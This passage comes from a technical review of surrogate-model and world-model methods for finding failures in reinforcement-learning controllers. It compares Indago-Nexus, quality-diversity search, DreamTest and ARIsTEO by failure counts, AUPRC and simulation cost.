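| Algorithm | Distance | Parking, knee | Parking, highest score | Driving, knee | Driving, highest score |
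|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE-MOEA | PCA | 69% | 25% | 57% | 72% |
| AGE-MOEA | Euclidean | 64% | 12% | 57% | 75% |
| NSGA-II | PCA | 73% | 10% | 55% | 71% |
| NSGA-II | Euclidean | 64% | 0% | 56% | 72% |

On Driving, choosing the highest score also found more unique failures in all four pairings, with a median of 6, compared with 5 or 5.5 for the knee point. On Parking, the version from the main comparison would have found only 4 unique failures with this rule, fewer than Indago's 5. Only the improvement on Parking therefore depends on the knee point.

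Indago's genetic algorithm had an input entropy of zero on Parking and 62% on Driving. Maximising the failure score on Parking seems to lead every search to the same kind of configuration, so the search needs a variety goal to find other kinds. On Driving, searches from different seeds already end on different roads. Adding variety as a goal should therefore help most where searches for the highest score keep finding similar configurations. A tester can check for this by comparing the configurations from just a few searches.

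The choice of rule also affected the number of failures. On Parking, ten knee-point tests failed compared with seven of the highest-scoring tests, even though knee-point tests have lower failure scores by design. The surrogate may score its top Parking configurations too high, in which case spreading the tests would reduce the effect of those errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Indago also selects the highest score and found 14.5 failures.

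On Driving, the highest-scoring tests failed far more often than the knee-point tests. With the Euclidean distance, a median of 50 failed, apparently the whole batch, compared with about 30 for the knee point. Such a high failure rate might mean that many of the tests were failures from training, returned with little or no change. The second goal does not prevent this because it measures distance from the archive, not from the training log.

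The PCA distance was not consistently better than the Euclidean distance, although Bartlett and colleagues describe it that way. PCA gave higher input entropy on Parking, but the Euclidean distance gave slightly higher input entropy on Driving in all four pairings. With the knee point, the Euclidean distance also gave higher output entropy on Driving, at 72% and 71% compared with 63% for PCA. On Humanoid, the results for PCA with the knee point are blank for both algorithms, and Bartlett and colleagues do not explain why. This may be why the main comparison uses the Euclidean distance.

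The choice of algorithm made little difference. Across their settings, AGE-MOEA found 4 to 7 unique failures on Parking and NSGA-II found 3 to 7. On Driving, both found 5 to 6.

All eight versions used the same type of surrogate, Indago's perceptron. In May 2026 the group posted a follow-up preprint, *Surrogate reloaded*, which has the same title as the student work on Parking surrogates. Xu and colleagues describe the preprint as a comparison of five surrogate architectures in which the best one depended on the task. The effect of a second goal measured in 2025 could therefore change on any of the tasks with a different surrogate.

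### The time to the first failure

According to Bartlett and colleagues, Indago-Nexus also reduced the time needed to find the first failure, by 18% on Parking, 36% on Humanoid and 67% on Driving. The medians are below, apparently in seconds, with the interquartile range in brackets:

| Task | Indago | Indago-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 150.53 (0.03) | 123.27 (27.51) |
| Humanoid | 150.50 (0.01) | 96.06 (29.95) |
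| Driving | 3,251.97 (0.35) | 1,072.26 (43.36) |

Indago's time to a first failure hardly varies between 50 repetitions, although it should, because the time a random search takes to find a failure depends on luck. The times are also almost identical on Parking and Humanoid, even though Indago found 14.5 failures on Parking and 2 on Humanoid. If $k$ failures are scattered at random through $n$ tests, the first appears on average at test $(n+1)/(k+1)$. In a batch of 50 tests, that is about the third test on Parking and the 17th on Humanoid.

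The numbers fit a total search time under a fixed limit much better than a time to first failure. Each of Indago's searches runs until a time limit, so generating a whole batch always takes about the same time. Fifty tests at 3 seconds each take 150 seconds, and fifty at 65 seconds each take 3,250. If this explanation is right, Bartlett and colleagues would have had to change the limits of 5 and 30 seconds that Biagiola and Tonella set, but they do not report the limits they used.

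If this is right, the 67% reduction comes from comparing a search that stops when progress stalls with Indago, which always runs to its limit. A shorter limit might have made Indago just as fast, possibly without losing any of the failures it found.

The hardware may also have affected the Driving times. Bartlett and colleagues ran a few of the Driving settings on a different machine and note that these runs were considerably faster, but they do not identify the settings. For AGE-MOEA with the Euclidean distance, switching from the knee point to the highest score left the Parking time almost unchanged, at 123 and 124 seconds, but raised the Driving time from 1,072 to 2,436 seconds. Choosing a different test from a finished front should take almost no time, so at least part of the increase on Driving probably comes from the difference in machines. The reported speed-up is therefore not good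 evidence that searching for variety finds failures sooner.

### What a Pareto front can miss

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that Pareto-based testing is inadequate for covering the regions of the input space that contain failures. They want to find failures throughout those regions, because failures from one small area may share a cause.

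Suppose that in the earlier example, test B leads to a collision and test D to a timeout. A developer would want both, but B dominates D, so D is not on the front. Dominance compares tests only by their values on the goals, and two tests with similar values can fail for different reasons. The problem is worse when every goal measures how severe a failure is, because the front then leaves out milder failures, even those with other causes.

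Indago-Nexus partly avoids this by changing its second goal after each search. Suppose the archive held four tests when the example began and the search now adds B. If D is 9 units from B, its mean distance to the archive rises from 4 to $(4 \times 4 + 9)/5 = 5$. The mean distance of a near copy of B falls from 5 to about $(4 \times 5 + 0)/5 = 4$. D is now further from the archive than the copy, so the copy no longer dominates it, and a later search could select D. This works only if different kinds of failure come from distant configurations. If two nearby configurations fail in different ways, adding one to the archive steers the search away from the other.

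### Keeping the best test for each behaviour

Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best test it has found in each one. It compares each test only with others in the same cell, so if B is a collision and D is a timeout, and the two fall in different cells, the search keeps both.

Robotics researchers use these algorithms to find many different controllers for one task, such as robots that leave a maze by different routes. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the roles. They kept the controller fixed and varied the starting situation $x$, so that each run produced a behaviour $b(x)$ and a total reward $R(x)$. A low reward means that the controller did badly, so for every cell $b$ the search looks for

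$$x^*_b = \arg\min_{x:\; b(x) = b} R(x).$$

The experiments used three standard tasks. In Lunar Lander, the controller lands a spacecraft. The starting situation is a push described by two numbers, and the behaviour is the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. In Bipedal Walker, the controller walks a robot over a course described by 15 codes, each for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. The behaviour is the robot's average position relative to the goal and the average angle of its body. In Taxi, the controller collects and delivers a passenger on an 18 by 13 map, and the behaviour is the number of actions needed for the pickup and the number needed for the drop-off.

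MAP-Elites, one of the two quality-diversity algorithms they tested, divides the behaviours into a 50-by-50 grid of cells. It starts with 1,000 random tests, then repeatedly changes a stored test slightly and runs the result. Suppose a push of (300, -200) makes the spacecraft touch down slowly near the middle, with a total reward of 150. A slightly different push lands it in the same cell with a lower reward of 40, so the new test replaces the first. A third push leads to a fast landing on the left, where the cell is empty, so the algorithm stores that test whatever its reward. At the end, the tester picks out the stored tests that failed.

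The other algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour. It scores a test by the average distance between its behaviour and the three most similar ones found so far. Mazouni and colleagues compared both with random testing and with MDPFuzz, which modifies starting situations and keeps the ones that lead to unusual sequences of states. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and they repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Compared with random testing, the number of distinct failing situations changed as follows:

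| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | -23% | -27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search performed better on Bipedal Walker, but its results varied more between repetitions, so Mazouni and colleagues recommend algorithms that balance quality with novelty. In these tests, a search that aimed for variety also found more failures, whereas on Parking, Indago-Nexus increased variety but found fewer failures.

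The evidence that the failures were more varied is weaker. The quality-diversity algorithms reached significantly more cells containing a failure than random testing did only on Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites reached 189% more and Novelty Search 138% more. The number of failures rose slightly more than that, so the number of failures per cell hardly changed. The algorithms covered more kinds of failure there mainly by finding more failures. On Bipedal Walker, they found many more failures but no more cells containing one.

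Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the final states of the failing episodes were. On Lunar Lander, these were up to 30% closer together under the quality-diversity algorithms than under random testing. Some of this is expected, because three times as many points in the same space will lie closer to their neighbours. They also suggest that the spacecraft may first touch the ground in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. The grid records only the first contact, so it would separate these failures even if they had the same cause.

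The choice of behaviour measures therefore matters as much as the choice of clusters did earlier. Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with four pairs of measures, which also drew on hip movement, joint forces and jumping. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more. A tester would not know in advance which pair would work.

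The experiments also kept all randomness in the simulators fixed, so each starting situation always led to the same behaviour. Without this, the same configuration in the Humanoid or Driving simulator might fall into different cells on different runs, and might fail in only some of them. A quality-diversity search would then have to repeat runs or accept a grid in which some results are due to chance.

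Its greatest disadvantage for slow simulators is that a test must run before it can be assigned to a cell. Indago-Nexus selects 50 tests without running the simulator, while each of these searches ran it 5,000 times, which would take almost 42 hours at 30 seconds per run. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of simulations by training a neural network to predict how an agent will behave in a new environment, so that the search can fill much of its grid from predictions. Indago's surrogate could not do this because it predicts only whether an episode will fail, not what happens during it.

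## Does simulating the whole episode predict failure better?

The surrogates discussed so far predict a failure score directly from a configuration. Indago's perceptron, for example, can learn which combinations of target, heading and parked cars tend to end in failure, but it gets no information about what the car did during the episode. DreamTest (Xu et al., October 2026) predicts the episode step by step and then estimates whether it ends in failure.

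Simulating the whole episode requires a more detailed training log. Besides each configuration and its outcome, DreamTest learns from the observation, action and reward at every step, and from a flag that marks the step on which the episode ended.

### World models

A world model is a learned substitute for a simulator. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, and usually also the reward and whether the episode ends. Applying it repeatedly produces a whole simulated episode, called a rollout. Researchers mostly use world models to plan actions or to train controllers, because practice inside the model reduces the number of real runs needed.

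DreamTest adapts the recurrent state-space model from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). This model describes the situation at step $t$ with two lists of numbers, and training determines what the numbers represent. The first list, $h_t$, is a memory that the model updates by a fixed rule. The second, $z_t$, is partly random, so the same configuration can lead to different episodes, such as one rollout in which a Humanoid robot falls and another in which it stays up.

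Xu and colleagues describe DreamTest as the first world model to serve as a surrogate for testing such controllers. An earlier, related paper, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, models how an environment behaves under a controller using automata, which have a limited set of states and transitions between them. It also offers these models as a basis for testing.

### From a configuration to an imagined episode

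A recurrent state-space model normally starts from observations of an episode that is already under way. A tester has only a configuration $x$, so Xu and colleagues added a network $f_{\text{in}}$ that computes the initial memory from it. A rollout then works as follows:

1. Compute $h_0 = f_{\text{in}}(x)$ and draw $z_0$ from a distribution that depends on $h_0$.
2. Predict the controller's next action $\hat{a}_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-1}$.
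3. Update the memory with a gated recurrent unit, a small network for processing sequences: $h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, [z_{t-1}, \hat{a}_t, e_x])$, where $e_x$ is an encoded copy of the configuration.
4. Draw $z_t$ from a distribution that depends on $h_t$.
5. Predict the probability $\hat{d}_t$ that the episode ends at this step and the probability $\hat{y}_t$ that it is a failure.
6. Return to step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or the rollout reaches its maximum length.

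The model receives the encoded configuration at every step so that it doesn't have to carry that information forward. In Driving, it therefore still has the shape of a bend when the car reaches it in the model's simulation.

Small networks called heads make the predictions in steps 2 and 5. The action head imitates the controller, so DreamTest doesn't need to run the real one. However, it learned from logged actions, many of which came from earlier versions of the controller. Xu and colleagues suggest querying the real controller instead in future work. Two more heads predict the next observation and the reward. Their predictions aren't used in the failure score, but training them helps the model represent what happens during the episode. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) includes a predictor similar to the termination head, which predicts whether an episode continues.

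During training on a logged episode, the model receives the real observation at each step, but during a rollout it has only its own predictions, so errors can build up. Training therefore penalizes the difference between two distributions for $z_t$, one computed with the real observation and one without it. Another penalty compares predictions several steps ahead. Tuning set the number of steps to 12 for Humanoid, 5 for Driving and 0 for Parking, which apparently turned off this second penalty for Parking.

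The failure head trains only on the last step of each logged episode. A car that later crashes may still be driving well halfway through the episode, so labelling that step a failure could be misleading.

### Calculating the failure score

DreamTest still needs a failure prediction for the whole episode, although it is uncertain when the episode will end. It weights the prediction at each step by the probability that the episode ends there:

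$$w_t = \hat{d}_t \prod_{s<t} (1 - \hat{d}_s), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t w_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t},$$

where $K$ is the number of rollouts. If a rollout stops while there is still some chance that the episode would continue, the remaining weight goes to the last step.

Suppose a rollout has three steps. The termination head predicts a 10% chance of ending at step 1 and, if the episode continues, a 50% chance of ending at step 2. Step 1 therefore has a weight of 0.10, step 2 has 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, and step 3 has the remaining 0.45.

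| Step | Weight | Failure prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

The rollout scores 0.695. If a second rollout from the same configuration scored 0.305, the average would be 0.5.

Taking the highest failure prediction instead would give 0.9. The result would still be 0.9 if the termination head predicted with probability near 1 that the car had parked at step 1, because the maximum doesn't depend on whether the episode reaches step 3.

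Each rollout also switches off a random selection of the network's units for the whole episode. This technique, called dropout, makes the rollouts behave like predictions from slightly different models.

### Measuring the ranking

Precision and recall depend on the score threshold above which the tester flags a configuration. Plotting precision against recall as this threshold is lowered gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises the whole ranking. The area is 1 if every failure ranks above every pass. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of failures in the data, so an AUPRC of 0.1 would be poor if 10% of the configurations fail but good if 1% do.

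Suppose a surrogate ranks ten configurations and the two failures are first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first failure and 2/4 at the second. AUPRC is commonly computed by averaging these values, which gives 0.75. The AUC from the student studies is the fraction of failure-pass pairs in which the failure ranks higher, which is 14/16 = 0.875.

Adding 90 easy passes to the bottom of the list raises the AUC to 194/196, or 0.99, although the tester would still run the same configurations first. The AUPRC stays at 0.75. When failures are rare, the AUC can therefore be high even if there are many false alarms near the top of the list.

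McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone does not make AUPRC a better measure than AUROC, contrary to the common view. They show that AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, which is appropriate when false alarms are a serious problem, as they are for a tester who can run only the 50 highest-scoring configurations.

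McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements within groups where positives are common. If most crashes happen on tracks with a sharp early bend, a surrogate could therefore get a good AUPRC by ranking those tracks well and still miss a rarer type of crash.

### Prediction accuracy

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with the perceptron and the near-miss regressor from Indago, Kriging, a polynomial model and a radial basis function network. They split each log ten times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. With the outcomes recorded in the log, the average AUPRC was:

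| Task | Random ranking | DreamTest | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.074 (perceptron) |
| Humanoid | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.178 (polynomial) |
| Driving | 0.115 | 0.393 | 0.263 (polynomial) |

The differences on Parking and Driving are statistically significant, but the one on Humanoid is not (p = 0.074). The paper's headline improvements of 97%, 12% and 39% come from a second comparison, in which Xu and colleagues reran the test configurations with the finished controller.

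An AUPRC of 0.156 is six times what a random ranking would score, but it is still low. If precision stayed at 0.156, the tester would run more than five passing configurations for every failure, compared with about 37 at the base rate in the log. DreamTest therefore saves many runs on Parking, but most of its alarms there are false.

The Parking figure is also uncertain. Each test set had about 1,020 configurations, but only about 26 were failures, and *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and one outcome is rare. The ten splits also reuse the same log, so their results are not fully independent and the significance tests may overstate significance.

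The near-miss regressor had the lowest AUPRC of the rivals on all three tasks, although it also learns more about an episode than whether it passed or failed. Learning a single number per episode was evidently not enough to improve the ranking. The polynomial, one of the oldest types of surrogate, beat Indago's perceptron on Humanoid and Driving.

### Unfamiliar configurations

A search can move away from the configurations in the log, so Xu and colleagues also built five test sets of unusual ones and ran the finished controller on all of them:

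| Test set | DreamTest AUPRC | Best rival AUPRC | DreamTest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, target spots missing from the training data | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the usual range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, the 20% with the most unusual torso height | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid, the 5% with the most unusual torso height | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
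| Driving, the 20% with the most total curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 |

DreamTest had the highest average AUPRC on every set, though its lead was not significant for new target spots or for the most extreme 5% on Humanoid. Its AUPRC was higher on very curved roads than on ordinary ones, but its AUC was lower (0.75 versus 0.83). The controller probably fails more often on very curved roads, which raises the AUPRC of any ranking, so AUPRC values shouldn't be compared between sets.

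The sets also differ in how unfamiliar they are. One in five ordinary Humanoid configurations would fall into the first Humanoid set, since Xu and colleagues took it from a random pool. The two Parking sets go further beyond the training data. DreamTest's ranking was good for cars that started further away, perhaps because they soon drove into familiar parts of the parking area, but only moderately better than guessing for new target spots. On those new spots, the radial basis function network had a slightly higher AUC than DreamTest, at 0.64, while the perceptron's AUC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

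### Where the improvement comes from

DreamTest has two advantages over its rivals. It learns from the step-by-step records, and it imagines an episode before giving a score. To separate them, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but attached a simple linear classifier to its encoding of the configuration, so that it predicted failure without imagining any steps. They also tried shorter rollouts and other ways of calculating the score. These are the AUPRC values on the logged outcomes:

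| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Direct classifier, no imagined steps | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| One imagined step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| A quarter of the full length | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Half of the full length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One rollout instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Average failure prediction | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
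| Highest failure prediction | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| Failure prediction at the last step | 0.062 | 0.178 | 0.150 |

Simulating the episode mattered most on Driving. Without it, the AUPRC fell to 0.177, lower than that of all five competing methods. A crash there depends on how the controller enters each bend, which can't be determined from the shape of the road alone. On Humanoid, the direct classifier did almost as well as the full model. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the configuration already contains the robot's posture and joint velocities, which largely determine whether it will keep its balance.

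On Parking, both advantages contributed. The direct classifier scored 0.121 and the perceptron 0.074, so more than half of DreamTest's lead over the perceptron came without simulating the episode. Simulation raised the score further to 0.156, an increase that is only just significant (p = 0.049).

A surrogate may be able to gain more from the step-by-step records alone than the direct classifier does. The direct classifier is linear and cannot adjust the encoding it uses, while the perceptron trains all its layers to predict failure. A more flexible classifier might have done better on Driving.

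On Humanoid, imagining half the episode gave a score of only 0.115, while the direct classifier reached 0.205 without any imagined steps. The lower score probably has to do with how the failure head was trained. It learned only from final steps, and 93% of Humanoid episodes last until the time limit, so in a shortened rollout it is applied to steps unlike most of those it was trained on. The low scores for short rollouts are therefore not a good measure of how much information the early steps contain.

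Averaging several rollouts was also important. With a single rollout, DreamTest did no better than the direct classifier on Parking and did worse on Humanoid. Dropout makes each rollout act like a slightly different model, so some of the improvement may come from averaging models, which often makes predictions more accurate, rather than from simulating different episodes. The other methods in this comparison were single models without such averaging.

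### How realistic are the imagined episodes?

Xu and colleagues compared the imagined episodes with real ones in three ways. The first row below gives the share of the variation in the controller's actions that the action head reproduced ($R^2$). The next three rows give the error in the predicted state after 30 steps, in standardised units, for DreamTest and two simple alternatives. The last row gives the rank correlation between imagined and real episode lengths.

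| Measure | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reproduced | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| State error, DreamTest | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| State error, assuming nothing changes | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| State error, using the average training episode | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Episode length correlation | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

On Parking, DreamTest's error was about a third lower than that of the average training episode. On Humanoid and Driving it was less than 10% lower, so after 30 steps its imagined states were not much closer to the real ones than that average, which ignores the configuration.

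It may seem surprising, then, that imagining the episode helped so much on Driving. The episode lengths offer a possible explanation. DreamTest was good at predicting which Driving episodes would be longer than others, and a car that leaves the road early has a short episode. It may need only a rough idea of when things go wrong to rank the roads well. (The low correlation on Humanoid matters less, because nearly all episodes there have the same length.)

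As with Indago's classifier, the tester needs the roads ranked correctly but doesn't need accurate probabilities. In DreamTest, the imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real one crashes, which pushes the failure scores towards zero. This doesn't change the ranking if it lowers all the roads' scores in a similar way. But if DreamTest missed the crash altogether on a road where the car usually crashes, that road could drop to the bottom of the ranking.

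*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found many such ranking errors in seven other world models. These models generate the observations of robots handling objects, and the real controller chooses the actions. For 60 pairs of similar situations in a simulator with two-armed robots, the paper tested whether each model predicted which one had the lower success rate. The best model was right for 68.5% of the pairs that differed in an object's position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, with ties counted as wrong. Repeating the runs in the ordinary simulator gave the right order at least 95% of the time.

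The world models also understated the difference in 95% of the comparisons. In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted a higher success rate, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

DreamTest was not among the seven, and it is a much smaller model that learned from the log of the controller it tests. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs with large differences in success rate, where a small change to the situation matters a lot. Still, hill climbing depends on comparisons between neighbouring configurations, and AUPRC over a whole log does not measure the accuracy of those comparisons. Even if a world model ranks the log well, a search that uses it could move in a poor direction near the edge of a failing region.

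Xu and colleagues would like to turn imagined episodes into readable failure reports. This would require the imagined episodes to fail in the same way as real ones, which is harder than ranking configurations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to arrange blocks by size. It failed while grasping the small block in 66% of real runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one world model's simulated runs, these figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer who relied on that model would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

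### Is the comparison fair?

None of the five rivals received the step-by-step records. Xu and colleagues regard this difference as the point of their method, since surrogates that take only configurations cannot use such records without a redesign. The comparison is therefore between two amounts of data as well as two types of model, and the direct classifier only partly separates their effects, for the reasons above. A stronger test would give a conventional network the same records, for example by training it to predict when the episode ends and how close the car comes to an obstacle, as well as whether it fails.

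The comparison also leaves out some promising surrogates that need only configurations and outcomes. The boosted trees that Ramai tested on Parking had an AUC of 0.82, almost the same as DreamTest's 0.83 on the logged outcomes. This suggests that DreamTest's lead on Parking could be smaller against a better surrogate. It does not show that the trees are as good as DreamTest, because the two studies used different test data and Ramai's perceptron also had a higher AUC than Xu and colleagues' (0.69 compared with 0.65).

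No independent group appears to have replicated the DreamTest results yet. The closest outside support comes from research on a related problem, predicting from recent camera images whether a robot will stay safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) compares predictors that estimate safety directly with predictors that first use a world model to forecast what will happen. The world-model predictors did better on tasks that required looking far ahead, which fits DreamTest's large improvement on Driving. An earlier version of that work, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), notes that forecast images tend to differ systematically from real ones, so the predictors need extra measures to judge them reliably. The predictors in both papers start from images of a run in progress, whereas DreamTest has to simulate the episode from its configuration alone.

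## How much simulation does the surrogate save?

Surrogates exist to avoid simulator runs, but training them and searching with them also takes time. The total time for a round of testing is

$$\text{training} + \text{search} + n\,r,$$

where $n$ is the number of simulator runs and $r$ is the time per run. Random testing needs no training and almost no search time, but many more runs. A surrogate saves time overall only if the runs it avoids would have taken longer than its training and search.

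### New failures in 50 runs

Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs per task and counted the failures that were not already in the training log. The best results came from ensembles, which average the failure scores of ten separately trained models. Over ten repetitions, the average numbers of new failures were:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | below 1 |
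| Best method without a surrogate | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Indago-Nexus | 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Best rival ensemble | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest ensemble | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

(Xu and colleagues list Indago-Nexus among the methods without a surrogate, although it searches with Indago's perceptron.)

On Parking, random testing needed 100 runs for each new failure, and Indago-Nexus needed 8.8. The DreamTest ensemble needed 3.4, and the best rival ensemble, made of perceptrons and used with a genetic algorithm, needed 4.5. Replacing random testing with the perceptrons therefore saves about 95 runs per failure, and replacing the perceptrons with DreamTest saves about one more. The type of surrogate still matters, because ensembles of Kriging, polynomial and radial basis function models found at most 1.5 new failures with the same genetic algorithm.

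DreamTest's lead over the best rival is statistically significant on Parking (p = 0.019) and Driving (p = 0.005) but not on Humanoid (p = 0.10). Xu and colleagues report no significance tests against random testing or Indago-Nexus, though a gap as large as 14.5 to 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Each ensemble's figure comes from its best search on that task. Picking the best search probably helps the rivals more than DreamTest, because they had eleven combinations of surrogate and search and DreamTest had three. With the genetic algorithm on Parking, the perceptron ensemble found slightly more new failures than the DreamTest ensemble (11.2 compared with 10.1).

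### A break-even calculation for Parking

Xu and colleagues compare methods by number of simulator runs, but their timings also allow a rough comparison by time. Training one DreamTest model for Parking takes about 20 minutes, so training an ensemble of ten takes about 200. Hill climbing, the best search on Parking, then takes up to an hour to produce 50 tests. It therefore takes up to about 260 minutes to reach the first simulator run.

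After that, each new failure takes 3.4 runs instead of 100. If a run lasts 30 seconds, the surrogate saves about 48 minutes per failure. Since $260/48 \approx 5.4$, it is ahead of random testing by the sixth failure.

If a run lasts one second, the surrogate saves only 97 seconds of simulation per failure, and the same calculation gives a break-even point of more than 150 failures. But one hour of hill climbing produces only 50 tests, which reveal about 14.5 new failures, so the tester would have to repeat the search about ten times to find 150. The search alone takes about 248 seconds per failure, while random testing takes only 100 seconds per failure in total, so hill climbing is slower however many failures the tester needs.

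Ranking is much quicker. The ensemble needs about 10 milliseconds to score a configuration, so a pool of 3,000 takes 30 seconds. Hill climbing may score up to 5,000 configurations for each test it proposes. If a batch of 50 tests takes search time $S$ and contains $F$ new failures, the time per failure after training is

$$\frac{S + 50r}{F}.$$

With the DreamTest ensemble, ranking found 6.6 new failures per batch on Parking, which gives these times in seconds:

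| Time per run | Random testing | Ranking | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 252 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 232 | 352 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 2,277 | 1,283 |

If each run takes one second, ranking has to find about 137 failures before the time it saves makes up for the 200 minutes of training. Ranking also finds failures faster than hill climbing when runs last less than about a minute, even though hill climbing finds more than twice as many failures in 50 runs.

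These figures are only an illustration, based on the assumption that later batches contain as many new failures as the first and on the upper end of the 30 to 60 minutes reported for hill climbing. That time seems to include the 50 simulator runs. Runs on Parking may also be much shorter than 30 seconds. A complete batch with ranking took 25 to 30 minutes on Driving, but as little as 2 minutes on one of the other tasks, which leaves less than 2 seconds per run after subtracting 30 seconds for scoring.

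The calculation also leaves out tuning. Xu and colleagues allowed 60 trials to choose each surrogate's settings. If each trial took 20 minutes, tuning would add 20 hours and raise the break-even point for hill climbing with 30-second runs from six failures to about 32. A tester who can reuse the settings for the next controller avoids most of this extra time.

Running several simulators at once favours random testing. Xu and colleagues' workstation had 64 processor cores. If each core could run its own simulator, random testing with 30-second runs would find a new Parking failure every 47 seconds. Hill climbing would still take about four minutes per failure, because nearly all of its time goes into the search.

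DreamTest may not be worth its extra training time either. A perceptron takes less than 10 minutes to train, so an ensemble of ten is ready at least 100 minutes before a DreamTest ensemble. On Parking, DreamTest saves one run per failure. At 30 seconds per run, and ignoring any difference in search time, DreamTest would have to find almost 200 failures to make up the delay. Its advantage on Parking is therefore mainly useful when each run is very slow or costly, as in tests on a physical robot.

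### Hill climbing in Driving

Driving takes longer to set up, since each DreamTest model takes about an hour to train and an ensemble needs ten models. With ranking, a batch takes up to 30 minutes, including the runs, and contains 12.2 new failures, or one every two and a half minutes. The best method without a surrogate found 0.7 failures in 50 runs, or one every 36 minutes at 30 seconds per run. Including training, the surrogate takes less total time after about 18 failures, which the tester can expect to reach in the second batch.

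With hill climbing, the same ensemble takes more than ten times as long to find each failure as the best method without a surrogate. Valid neighbouring roads were so hard to find that a batch took 30 to 40 hours, and it contained only 4.7 new failures, or one every six to nine hours. The perceptron took just as long, so a faster surrogate would not have helped. Ranking avoids the problem because it draws new roads instead of changing old ones.

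### Surrogates built during testing

All these calculations assume that the tester already has a training log. At 30 seconds per run, a tester without one would need 42 hours to produce a log as long as the one for Parking, which has 5,099 episodes. Random testing would find about 50 failures in that time.

An alternative is to start with very little data and improve the surrogate as testing goes on. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, do this with a tool called ARIsTEO. They designed it for engineering models that take hours to simulate. Their main example is a model of a satellite, which needs about 84 minutes to simulate one day. A test input consists of four temperature signals over that day, and the test fails if the satellite's orientation is ever more than 2 degrees from its target. ARIsTEO works as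 follows:

1. Run the real model once and record its inputs and outputs at every time step.
2. Fit a surrogate to this record.
3. Search for an input that makes the surrogate violate the requirement.
4. Run this input on the real model.
5. If the real model also violates the requirement, stop. If not, add the new record to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

The surrogate predicts each output from earlier inputs and outputs. In its simplest form, with input $u$, output $y$ and error $e$, the equation is

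$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b\,u_{t-1} + e_t,$$

and fitting the surrogate means finding $a$ and $b$. One run is enough to begin with, because a simulated day contains almost 2.8 million time steps. Indago's perceptron would get a single training example from the same run. ARIsTEO is closer to DreamTest, which also learns how the system behaves from step to step.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, which runs the real model for every input it tries. They estimated that the full set of experiments would take about 50 years on the satellite model, so they used five quicker models and repeated each setting 100 times. On average, ARIsTEO found a violation in 48% of its attempts and S-Taliro in 24%. The paper describes this as 23.9% more violations, but that is the difference in percentage points, and ARIsTEO actually found about twice as many.

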